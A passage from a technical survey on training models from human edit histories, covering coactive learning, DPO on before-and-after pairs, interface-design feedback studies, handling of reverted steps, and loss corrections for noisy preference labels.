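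Another option is to model how the person learns. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone trying different desk arrangements to see what works. In the paper's simulations, an observer watched five choices by a person who was still discovering which of four options gave the highest reward. For three of the five learning strategies tested for the person, watching made the observer's estimate worse if it assumed the person already knew the best option. Using the right model of the person improved the estimate for all five.

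The easiest strategy to interpret was "win-stay, lose-shift", in which people repeat a choice that worked and switch after one that didn't. Their next choice shows whether they liked the last result. A designer who keeps good changes and undoes bad ones does something similar. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that people who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than people with settled habits, because changes in their behaviour are informative too.

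The learner doesn't have to know exactly how the person learns. In a simulated grid world with 25 possible preferences, Giles and Chan gave each preference a starting probability of 4%. When the learner wrongly assumed that the person's behaviour was fixed, the probability of the true preference was still barely above 4% after 181 attempts. When it assumed that the person was learning but had the details of the learning rule wrong, that probability usually rose much higher, often to 20% or more. The simulated people in both studies followed simple rules and received a clear reward after each choice. A designer who tries a photo, however, gets only an impression of how it looks, and may need to see it next to the finished heading before deciding.

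## Treating a person's whole edit as one comparison

Inferring why a designer made each edit requires assumptions that are hard to check. A simpler method compares only the draft a person received with the version they left, so each session gives one preference pair, $S_n \succ S_0$. An abandoned map or a half-finished swap along the way can't produce a false label, because the intermediate versions aren't in the data. The label is correct if the final version is better than the draft, even if it isn't the best possible, but sometimes the final version is no better.

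### Learning from small improvements

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) worked out what a learner can achieve with this kind of feedback. In coactive learning, a system produces an output, a person returns a somewhat better one, and the system updates itself before the next request. Their main example is web search. If a search engine lists results A, B, C and D and the user clicks B and D, the user would presumably have preferred B, D, A, C, although a better order may exist.

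A longer paper, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), *Coactive Learning*, measures the quality of an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Feedback is α-informative if

$$U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t) = \alpha\,\big[U(y^*_t) - U(y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

Here $U$ is how much an output is worth to the person, $y_t$ is the draft in round $t$, $\bar y_t$ is the edited version, and $y^*_t$ is the best possible output. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap in $U$ between the draft and the best output that an edit is supposed to close. The slack $\xi_t$ accounts for edits that close more or less than that share.

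Suppose a draft is worth 4 points, the best possible screen is worth 10, and $\alpha = 0.5$, so an edit should gain 3 points. If the designer raises the screen to 7, the slack is 0. If they lower it to 3, the slack is 4, and if they raise it to 9, the slack is −2. The 2012 paper didn't allow negative slack, so an unusually good edit couldn't make up for a bad one.

The learner doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or the slack. It scores an output as a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(y)$, shows the person the output with the highest score, and then updates the weights:

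$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(\bar y_t) - \phi(y_t)$$

This is the rule that Losey and colleagues used for robot corrections, with a step size of 1. It failed in the grocery bag example because the robot updated after the first push, whereas a coactive learner waits until the person has finished.

The intermediate steps give this learner no extra information. The size of its update doesn't depend on its current weights, so if it updated after every step of a session, the intermediate versions would cancel and it would finish with the same weights as if it had compared only the first and last versions. With DPO, the steps cancel only in the first update.

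### What persistent slack does

Regret here is how much worse the learner's drafts are than the best possible outputs, averaged over $T$ rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector and $w_*$ holds the person's true weights. The proof rests on the fact that people can't go on making large improvements forever. Each improvement moves $w$ further in the direction of $w_*$, by exactly the amount of utility gained. But the learner always shows its highest-scoring output, so a correction never points in the direction in which $w$ already points, and $w$ can't grow longer than $2R\sqrt T$. The total improvement over $T$ rounds is therefore at most $2R\sqrt T\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. If the edits keep closing a fixed share of the gap, the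 gap has to shrink.

The second term of the bound halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, and Shivaswamy and Joachims showed that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The first term is the average slack divided by $\alpha$, and it doesn't shrink if people keep making mistakes. Suppose an edit closes half the remaining gap on average but also introduces mistakes worth 0.4 points. Then $\alpha = 0.5$, the average slack is 0.4, and the bound never falls below 0.8. When the drafts are 0.8 points short of the best, an average edit gains 0.4 points and loses 0.4, so it no longer shows the learner how to improve.

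Whole-edit comparisons are most useful while the drafts are poor, because once a draft is as good as it can be, any edit that changes its quality makes it worse.

Shivaswamy and Joachims saw the effect of slack in simulations with a public set of web search ratings. When users gave feedback that no weighted sum of features could fit, regret levelled off above zero. Regret was slightly higher when users looked through 25 results instead of 10 before choosing the best five. The ratings were noisy, and a user who looks through more results for the highest ratings is more likely to pick one that is rated too high.

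The guarantee also depends on the person editing the learner's own latest draft. Because designers usually add elements, the learner may at first give too much weight to fullness. It would then produce a screen that is too full, and the designer would delete some elements, which would bring the weight back down. A fixed set of logs can't correct the learner this way, because PLay, not the learner, produced every draft.

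### Coactive learning for language models

The original algorithm needs hand-made features. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, replaced the weighted sum with a language model and the update with DPO. Their algorithm, CoRLL, repeats four steps:

1. Sample one or more responses to a request and show the person the one that the model's implied reward ranks highest.
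2. Take back the edited response.
3. Store the pair, with the edited response as the preferred one.
4. After a batch of pairs, typically 64, make one DPO update.

They proved a similar regret bound for any method of learning from pairs. The slack term is the same, and the second term depends on how much utility the learner loses by misjudging the pairs it sees. No one can compute that second term in advance for a large network, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

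Tucker and colleagues simulated the people by training an expert model for each task and treating its implied reward as the truth. For each draft, the expert model generated five alternatives, and the simulated user returned the one with the smallest improvement over the draft. In a second version, the expert model rewrote only the last few tokens (word fragments) of the draft. CoRLL learned from both kinds of edit, even when only the last five tokens changed.

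To add false labels, they had the simulated user return the best of the five alternatives even when none beat the draft, and the learner recorded it as an improvement. This happened more often as the learner got better. Towards the end of training, over 35% of the labels were wrong for summaries of Reddit posts and over 45% for chatbot replies. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the original model's.

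| Training feedback | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, all labels right | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Edits, some labels wrong | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Choices between two of the model's own outputs, all labels right | 56.0% | 54.4% |

The false labels made almost no difference, but they were mild, because the best of five attempts by an expert is unlikely to be much worse than the draft. The slack formula depends on how much worse edits make the output as well as how often, so a large number of near-ties can matter less than a few serious mistakes. The false labels also came mainly late in training, after the model had done most of its learning.

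In a smaller experiment with film reviews, Tucker and colleagues deliberately inserted false labels, and CoRLL still improved when about 40% of the labels were wrong. For each false label, the simulated user again returned the best available response that was worse than the draft. A real person who accidentally deletes an important sentence would do more damage.

The last row of the table shows the usual way to collect preferences, which did worse even with perfect labels. A person who chooses between two outputs can only rank what the model already produces, whereas an edit can introduce something new. Shivaswamy and Joachims found a much larger advantage for edits in web search, where fewer than 100 edited rankings did as well as about 28,000 comparisons.

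### Edits as examples, preferences and costs

A before-and-after pair can also be used as more than a preference. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use the same edit. The model can imitate the edited text, learn with DPO that the edited text is better than the draft, or learn to predict how much people will change a draft and then try to write drafts that they will change less.

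The third use requires a measure of how much the person changed the draft. They take the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited text, and divide it by the number of words in the draft. If someone replaces 12 words of a 60-word email, the result is 0.2. It can exceed 1 if the person adds more words than the draft contained. RARE applied a similar idea to layouts, using the distance to the finished screen.

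Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had used edit distance in the same way in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference behind an edit in words, such as a liking for short sentences. When a similar request arrives, CIPHER adds the stored descriptions to the prompt instead of retraining the model.

Edit distance is easy to compute, but it measures how much text changed, not how much the change mattered. Adding the word "not" to a contract barely increases it, while turning three paragraphs into bullet points increases it a lot. A draft also gets the best possible score, zero, if the reader was too busy to correct it.

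### Why repeated editing can converge

To analyse the three uses, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a person who asked for $x$ and received $y$ turns it into $y'$. They assume the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}, \qquad \pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

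Here $c(x,y)$ is the average amount of editing $y$ needs. The ideal distribution $\pi_*$ stays fairly close to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but favours outputs that need little editing. Under this assumption, people sometimes turn a better text into a worse one, but they do the reverse more often.

For example, suppose an email can either have a greeting or not, and the ideal mix is 80% with and 20% without. The balance equation then requires people to add a missing greeting four times as often as they delete an existing one, say 40% of the time and 10% of the time. If no draft starts with a greeting, 40% of the emails have one after the first round of editing. If new people then edit the results in each later round, the share rises to 60%, 70%, and 75%, and approaches 80%, even though they delete one in ten of the existing greetings each time.

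Misra and colleagues proved that this convergence is general. If people have at least a probability $\gamma$ of producing the best response from any starting text, then

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_*\rVert_{TV} \le (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_*\rVert_{TV}$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of texts before a round of editing, $q \circ \pi$ is the distribution afterwards, and the total variation distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. The proof has two parts. The balance equation implies that a round of editing leaves $\pi_*$ unchanged. And since every text has at least a probability $\gamma$ of becoming the best response, that share of the results no longer depends on where the editing started. In the email example $\gamma$ is 0.4, so the distance has to shrink by at least 40% in each round, and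 it actually halves.

The lemma describes a whole collection of texts, so it allows many individual edits to make a text worse. Once the emails have reached the ideal mix, improvements and setbacks are equally common. Of every 100 emails, 8 lose a greeting (10% of 80) and 8 gain one (40% of 20). If a learner's drafts were already distributed this way, the label "the edited version is better" would be correct for only half of the drafts that changed.

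For poorer drafts, the labels are informative, and the balance equation makes them fit the Bradley–Terry model. A pair can arise because the model wrote $y$ and someone changed it to $y'$, or the other way round. Weighing the two possibilities gives

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

If the model writes emails with and without a greeting equally often, 80% of the changed pairs will favour the greeting. The other 20% are the ordinary inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, so there's no need to remove them.

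The weak point is that $\pi_*$ includes the original model's probabilities. Suppose two greetings are equally good and people swap each for the other 10% of the time. If the model writes "Dear" nine times as often as "Hello", the balance equation fails, because it requires people to change "Hello" to "Dear" at nine times the rate of the reverse. People start from "Dear" more often, so it will be the rejected draft in 90% of the changed pairs, and DPO will learn that "Hello" is better. New drafts from the updated model would reveal the mistake, but a fixed dataset doesn't include them.

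### How the three uses compare

Imitating edited texts works well if people fix nearly everything in one round of editing. If they don't, the model learns to produce texts that still need another round. In the example where no draft has a greeting, it would learn to include one 40% of the time instead of 80%. DPO can improve on the edited texts because it learns a direction of improvement, but it needs data that covers the outputs it will later produce. Learning the cost works best if the cost depends on the output in a simple way.

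Misra and colleagues tested the first two on summaries and emails. A language model simulated a user with hidden preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". A strong user applied all of its preferences to every draft, while a weak user applied a random few. The training data were 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type of user. They measured the average cost over 200 new requests, always with the strong user.

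They also tried two ways to combine the methods. One adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss. The other keeps the three trained models (imitation, DPO and the combined loss) and chooses among them for each new request. It favours the model whose outputs have needed the least editing so far but occasionally tries the others.

| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
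|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when the training edits came from the weak user, especially for summaries. The weak user's edits hurt DPO less, but DPO trained on the strong user's edits to summaries did worse than no training. One reason may be that DPO made the models repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions.

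Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries, while for emails DPO alone was as good or better. Misra and colleagues recommend choosing among trained models because, in its worst setting, this method fell only 0.159 short of the best method, the smallest such gap of any method. But the gap for adding the losses was 0.161, and the errors on the two figures are 0.04 and 0.01, so the two methods are equally good by this measure. The results looked similar when a different language model played the user during testing. Misra and colleagues didn't test a model trained to lower a predicted cost, which they considered too hard to implement.

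### When the next edit depends on memory

The balance equation gives a single probability for each change from one text to another. The assumption is that the next edit can depend on the current text but not on what the person has already tried, which does not hold when the person is running planned experiments.

Suppose every designer who receives the dating screen adds a second photo, dislikes it, deletes it and stops. Each designer sees the original screen twice, adding the photo the first time and leaving the screen alone the second time. A model without memory can only average the two, so it estimates that designers add the photo half the time and always delete it once it is there. The balance equation then gives an ideal mix of two thirds without the photo and one third with it, even though no designer kept it.

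Earlier edits do seem to affect later ones in real editing, since Reid and Neubig's model predicted the next edit better when it was given the previous ones. The experiments by Misra and colleagues can't test the assumption, because their simulated user is given only the request, the draft and its own preferences.

Comparing only the start and end of a session avoids the problem. If $q$ describes a complete session instead of a single edit, it doesn't matter what the designer remembered along the way, as long as the result depends only on the draft and the request. The lemma then applies to a series of sessions in which each person finishes their work and hands it to someone new. It doesn't establish whether one designer's $S_{200}$ is better than their $S_{100}$.

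If a designer tries changes to a screen and then undoes them all, the finished screen is identical to the draft. Comparing only those two versions leaves the experiment out of the data and teaches the learner nothing. A learner that scores drafts by edit distance does worse, because it gives the draft a perfect score even though the designer may have spent eight minutes trying to improve it before giving up. It would be safer to set aside sessions with many edits and no overall change than to count them as approval.

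### How often other people prefer the edited version

These pairs are cleanest when people set out to improve the text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), labellers made small edits to improve summaries of Reddit posts, and different labellers then compared the two versions without knowing which was the original. They preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, or 84.1% according to its main text. On ordinary pairs of summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

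The preference was stronger when the edit made the summary longer (88.6%) than when it made it shorter (76.2%). A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons exaggerated the difference, choosing 89.2% of the longer versions and only 66.0% of the shorter ones. A learner trained on edits that mostly add material could easily develop the same bias toward longer summaries.

People's behavior can also reveal improvements when they aren't trying to teach a system anything. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering questions with Google, and moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the first list. According to five other people's ratings, the new order was better for about 60% of the searches and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were unchanged, and a learner can easily detect and discard those.

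Interface design is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues studied 21 designers with 2 to more than 30 years of experience. Each spent 10.5 minutes on each of four kinds of feedback: ranking two screens, writing comments on a screen, drawing boxes on it with notes attached ("sketching"), and revising it directly. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the screen's code to follow the designer's notes, and the result became the preferred screen in the pair.

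Six of the researchers then reviewed a sample of the pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better or where each pair came from. The last column in the table treats their agreement as label accuracy and uses the random-flip formula, by which a label is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct one.

| Feedback | Pairs | Researchers agreed | Rough worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
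| Revision | 64 | 76.1% | 17 |
| Sketch | 181 | 63.6% | 13 |
| Comment | 152 | 57.3% | 3 |
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | 0 |

The designers spent the same amount of time on each kind of feedback, so the last column also roughly compares how useful each kind was for the time spent. Each revision took about 17 times as long as a ranking, but by this measure revisions were worth the extra time. The estimate for rankings is very uncertain, though. The researchers made 695 judgements, and if they divided them evenly among the four kinds, the true agreement for rankings could be as high as 57%. The 1,063 rankings would then be equivalent to about 20 correct labels.

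Agreement also means something different for rankings. Suppose one screen is better by a score difference of 1, so that 73% of people prefer it. If the label comes from a revision that produced the better screen, a researcher will agree with it 73% of the time. If the label comes from a designer's ranking, the researcher will agree with it only when both people prefer the better screen or both prefer the worse one, which happens 61% of the time.

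The revised pairs probably had larger differences in quality as well. Wu and colleagues used an automatic score to keep only the best 8 of the 32 screens generated for each description, and drew the ranking pairs from those 8, so designers often had to choose between two screens of similar quality with different faults. A designer revising a screen can fix the fault that bothers them most, and even if another designer would have fixed it differently, both revisions can be better than the original.

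### Which feedback trained the best generator

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to score about 400,000 generated screens. They then trained the generator to prefer the highest-scoring screen for each description over a randomly chosen one. The same six researchers compared the results without knowing which model had produced which screen.

The generator trained on sketches did best, and the one trained on revisions came second, although the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Both beat the original generator. Training on comments or rankings gave no clear improvement over the original, and the generator trained on rankings came last. This pattern matches the rough values in the table, where sketches and revisions are close together and well ahead of the other two.

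The reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other generators that hadn't produced any of the screens the designers saw. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, then beat OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers were the judges throughout, so a model could have gained an advantage by matching their taste. The comparisons were blind, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely.

For a team that has to pay designers for feedback, sketching looks like the better choice. A sketch takes a little over a minute, compared with about three and a half for a revision, and still shows what is wrong and where. But the quality of the label depends on the language model that carries out the instructions. "Make this text larger" is easier to follow than "the screen has poor information hierarchy," which may be why comments did so much worse. Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of such comments.

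When designers are going to revise the screen anyway, as they do in everyday work, collecting the before-and-after pair takes no extra work from them, so there's no reason to wait for a sketch. A team could also ask a second designer to compare the two versions. This takes about 13 seconds at the pace of the ranking task and would catch some of the sessions that left the screen worse.

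## Training on the finished version and using earlier ones as context

A before-and-after pair leaves out everything the designer did in between. Li and colleagues also wanted to use the intermediate versions, but they thought it too hard to define a reliable reward between edits. They gave up on comparisons and fine-tuned a small version of Gemini 1.5, a Google model that reads text and images, to write the code for an improved screen. In most of their set-ups, the model learns to produce the finished design, and earlier versions appear only in its input.

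Training uses the ordinary loss for language models. If the target code consists of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_L$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}, \text{input})$$

which makes the recorded target more probable. No version carries a label that calls it better or worse than another, so a temporary setback can't produce a false one. If a half-finished swap leaves a button on top of a photo, that version is useful as an input, because it gives the model practice at getting from an overlap to a finished screen. It does harm only as a target, because the model would then learn to produce the overlap.

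### The four set-ups

All the models receive the written request and the screenshot and code of one version. They differ in what else they receive and what they learn to write. The last column gives the FID when the draft is the only screen supplied at test time (lower is closer to finished designs).

| Set-up | Input in training | Target in training | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLay, for comparison | Draft | Finished design | 31.8 |
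| Direct | Draft | Finished design | 24.8 |
| Direct | Random intermediate version | Finished design | 23.2 |
| Hop, late targets | Any earlier version | Version near the end | 23.1 |
| Hop, five stages | Version from one stage | Version from a later stage | 25.6 |
| Single revision | Draft and one intermediate version | Finished design | 22.3 |
| Multi-revision | Draft and up to 20 intermediate versions | Finished design | 23.2 |

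The hop models rely on later versions usually being better than much earlier ones. For the late-target variant, Li and colleagues drew the target's position from a bell curve centred 90% of the way through the history, then picked any earlier version as the input. For the other variant, they divided each history into five equal stages and drew the input and target from different stages. Ten draws per history gave 55,000 training pairs.

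The prompt for the single- and multi-revision models presents the intermediate versions as edits the model has already made, with an instruction to follow them and improve the screen further. There are no edits to supply at test time, so the researchers supply a second copy of the draft instead.

The largest improvement in the table, from 31.8 to 24.8, came from replacing PLay with Gemini, not from using intermediate versions. Both models learned to turn drafts into finished designs.

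Intermediate versions seem to help as training inputs. Using a random one instead of the draft lowered FID from 24.8 to 23.2, and adding one to the draft lowered it to 22.3, even though neither model received human edits at test time. This is probably because the inputs were more varied. The training set has only 5,500 drafts, but each history contains many other screens that lead to the same finished design. Adding up to 20 versions at once did no better than adding one, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model handled the longer input poorly.

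They conclude that intermediate versions don't help as targets, but their results are less clear. The hop model with late targets scored 23.1, as good as the better direct model. Only the five-stage variant did worse than training on drafts alone. If every pair of stages was equally likely, 40% of that variant's targets came from the last stage and 10% came from the second, which includes the point where the average screen looked least like finished work. The same draft could also have a half-built target in one example and a nearly finished one in another, with nothing to indicate how far the model should jump.

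These differences are all small. The Gemini models span 3.3 points, Li and colleagues give no error bars, and errors in the earlier study by Xie and colleagues were as large as 4.5, so repeating the training could change the order. Li and colleagues also didn't train a reward model on the new data, so we can't tell from their experiment whether imitation is better than RARE's approach. The two had practically tied on the smaller dataset.

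### Giving the model a designer's edits

The scores improved much more when the model received real edits at test time. With one intermediate version, the single-revision model's score fell from 22.3 to 13.7. The multi-revision model's score fell from 23.2 to 17.1 with one version and to 10.5 with several. The designers' own finished screens score about 6.

Those versions came from the same sessions as the finished designs, though, and a late one already contains most of the finished design. In the five-stage averages, screens three quarters of the way through a session have an FID of 21.2, which is better than any of these models achieved from the draft alone at the default settings. If FID falls in a straight line from there, a model that copied a version from the 90% mark would score about 12. Ten versions drawn at random include at least one from the last tenth of the session 65% of the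 time, and twenty do so 88% of the time. Much of the 10.5 could therefore come from copying the latest version supplied. The obvious baseline is to return that version unchanged and measure its FID.

The single-revision result is harder to explain this way. By the same rough interpolation, copying one random intermediate version would score about 37 at worst, so a model that reached 13.7 must have made much of the remaining improvement itself. A better test would supply only versions from the first quarter of each session, which is closer to how people would use such a tool. A designer who makes a few changes and hands over the rest has no late versions to supply.

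### Asking the model to revise its own work

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the designer. They fed the model's output back in as the next round's input, and the table shows three rounds. Temperature controls how random the output is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

| Model | FID in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Outputs identical to the previous version |
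|---|---|---|
| Direct, random version as input | 23.2, 22.7, 22.6 | 3.4%, 61.1%, 91.0% |
| Single revision | 22.3, 22.3, 22.2 | 3.0%, 76.3%, 93.4% |
| Multi-revision | 23.2, 23.9, 23.9 | 0.5%, 64.6%, 81.3% |
| Multi-revision, temperature 2 | 18.4, 18.8, 19.0 | 0.5%, 24.0%, 26.4% |

After the first round, the models mostly copied their input, even though the screens were unfinished. They stopped improving at an FID of about 22, far short of the designers. Training encourages copying because a nearly finished input has a nearly identical target. The models had been trained on PLay's mistakes and on designers' half-finished work, but never on their own mistakes. Even the five-stage hop model, which should need several hops to finish a screen, improved only from 25.6 to 25.0 over three rounds.

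Raising the temperature reduced the copying but did not improve the later rounds. It improved the multi-revision model's first round by almost five points, which affects how we should read the other results, because FID depends on how much the screens in a set vary as well as on their average. A model that always picks the most likely token probably produces screens that are too alike, so some randomness brings the set closer to human work without making any single screen better.

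One human edit in the first round improved the multi-revision model's score from 23.2 to 17.1, which then worsened to 18.0 and 18.3 as the model continued without human edits. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that early guidance matters. But "early" refers to the model's first round, and the edit could come from late in the designer's session. A higher temperature reached 18.4 with no human help, so some of the benefit of human edits may come from extra variety.

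The difficulty extends beyond screens. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five language models and a group of people answer questions, then reconsider their answers with no new information. When they guessed a film reviewer's rating, every model's squared error rose, by 5% to 29%, while the people's average error fell by 18%. On multiple-choice maths questions, the models barely changed and the people's accuracy rose by 6%. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern, though today's strongest models may do better.

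Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains nothing new. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people also had no new information, yet they improved. Checking an answer can reveal a mistake already in it.

The models that Li and colleagues trained have no way to tell a better screen from a worse one, and a separate score may supply it. *GameUIAgent* (2026) describes a system that generates game screens, scores them and repairs the weak ones. On 28 character cards, up to two rounds of repair raised the average score from 5.93 to 6.89. The system kept the highest-scoring version of each card, so no final score could be lower than the first one. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is. Even so, 21 of the 28 cards improved.

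### What imitation leaves out

A reward model can score any screen, including one from a different generator, while a model trained by imitation can only write another screen. A team choosing the best of ten candidates could compare the probabilities the imitation model assigns to their code, but each extra token lowers the probability, so a screen with 16 elements would usually rank below one with 10. Dividing the log probability by the code's length removes that problem, but the result still measures how typical a screen is rather than how good it is.

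Imitation also has no explicit record of what the designer rejected. In the earlier example, a designer tries screen B, goes back to A and then makes C. The single-revision model may learn from this as "given A and B, write C", but it would get the same example if B had been a useful step on the way to C. Over many sessions, the model can learn that certain features rarely survive to the final version, but its training examples don't record that this designer preferred A to B.

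Training on the finished screens has one clear advantage over RARE's distance score. If two designers repair a button at position 10, one by moving it to 0 and the other by moving it to 20, the distance score can rate leaving it at 10 as highly as either repair. A model trained on the finished screens can give 0 and 20 a probability of one half each and never suggest 10. At temperature 0, though, it would show everyone the same position, either 0 or 20.

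### What later systems do with reverted steps

Several recent projects train on whole histories of design, writing or programming, but they differ widely in how they treat abandoned work. *Predictive Modeling* (Du, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has the most explicit filter. It describes a model trained to recommend the next command in Vectorworks, a program for designing buildings, starting from 32 billion rows of logs. For each undo in the logs, an algorithm searches backwards for the command it cancelled and removes both. A later redo restores the command. The right next command was among the model's top ten suggestions about 84% of the time.

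Matching undo commands misses work that people reverse by hand, as the programmers in Yoon and Myers's study often did. Comparing the contents of versions would catch more of it. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how editors regulate French Wikipedia, treats a revision as a revert if it is identical to any of the previous 15, and treats everything in between as reverted. It leaves both the reverts and the reverted revisions out of its record of text changes but keeps them in a separate table. The same rule would catch exact returns to an earlier version in a design log, though it would have to look back further than 15 versions if an experiment lasted 40 steps.

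Other projects avoid reverted steps by never recording them. *PSDesigner* (2026) works backwards from finished Photoshop files to a plausible series of operations, so its histories contain no abandoned ideas and may not resemble how anyone worked. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) took sequences of code edits from GitHub commits and kept only those that add lines and delete none, to keep a new task simple. The same filter would be a serious loss for interface design, because a model trained this way would get no practice at removing clutter.

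In *TailorCoPilot*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) record experts designing sewing patterns. Their software saves a version when the expert asks, but only if it passes a check that the outlines close and the seams match. The expert can break the pattern between saves, and the operations that repair it stay in the record. This handles changes that make a pattern worse until they are complete, because the half-finished pattern is never saved as a version. The check doesn't exclude a version with a collar that the expert sewed correctly but then disliked.

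The model succeeded on 10 of 15 difficult tasks after training on textbook examples and expert histories, on 3 after training on textbook examples alone, and on none without either. The expert histories clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that the intermediate versions were responsible, because adding the histories also gave the model more examples and more realistic ones.

In *NES*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit from the previous ones. They merge overlapping edits, which probably hides many quick reversals, and use a language model to check whether each edit follows from the history. If it doesn't, they keep the example but change its target to "make no suggestion". This trains the tool to suggest nothing when the next edit is unpredictable, whether or not that edit was good.

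Training on earlier versions can be useful even when some of them move further from the final one. In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on every version of a program that students ran, including these wrong turns. They trained others on artificial histories that built up the final program line by line. Starting from a program that failed to run, the model trained on real histories reached a working one at least 60% of the time, compared with 39% to 45% for those trained on artificial ones. Letting the artificial histories add and delete lines anywhere made little difference. Real histories differ from artificial ones in many ways, but a model can hardly learn from histories without wrong turns which mistakes are common and how people fix them.

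Ross and colleagues also gave the model each student's identity. When they substituted the identity of a student who wrote many programs and rarely backtracked, more of the repaired programs ran, but they looked less like the original student's work. A developer could use the same method to keep sessions with a lot of backtracking in the training data and still prompt the model for steady work.

Models can also learn mistakes from such data. Deshpande and colleagues removed actions with no visible effect from their Figma recordings, but this would keep both the addition of a photo and its undo, since both are visible. One of their models learned to click almost the same spot twice in a row when it should have moved down a list, which they attribute to stray clicks that remained after cleaning. Their tests measured how well the models operate software, so the results don't show whether the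 designs got any better.

In writing, imitating the process has even made the text worse. For *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded about 62,000 edits by ten graduate students, trained a Llama model on them, and had it revise the abstracts of four award-winning papers for 100 rounds each. The trained model switched between planning, drafting and revising more as people do, but all three human judges found the untrained model more fluent and coherent. In a published example, both models ended by returning the same text twice, much as the screen generators did.

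A model trained on a history that contains a mistake and its correction learns to make the mistake as well as correct it. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) addresses this in a model that writes by inserting text, moving a cursor and deleting. The training histories are synthetic, and before about 5% of the words or word fragments, a wrong one is inserted and then deleted. The loss skips the wrong one but includes the deletion, so the model learns only the correction. After this training, the smaller version of the model deleted an accidental repetition about 85% of the time and a correct word at most 4% of the time. It rarely caught plausible mistakes, and three AI judges rated its writing about the same as before.

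The same approach would work for a photo that a designer adds and then deletes. The model would see the photo in its input and train on deleting it, but the loss would skip the step that added it. Diab knew which words were wrong because the training program had put them there. In a design log, an exact return to an earlier version also shows which steps were the mistake, but if the designer dismantles an idea piece by piece and keeps part of it, someone has to work out which steps those were.

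## Losses that allow for a known rate of wrong labels

We can leave a designer's mistakes out of the loss only if we know which steps were mistakes. Another correction needs only the flip rate $\varepsilon$, the fraction of "later is better" labels that are false. If 20% of the labels are false, a suitable loss can allow for that without identifying which ones.

### A loss that is right on average

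The idea comes from classification. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), looked for a loss whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. For a preference pair with margin $m$, the ordinary loss is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, and reversing the label changes it to $\ell(-m)$. The corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ therefore has to satisfy two equations, one for each direction of the true label:

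$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

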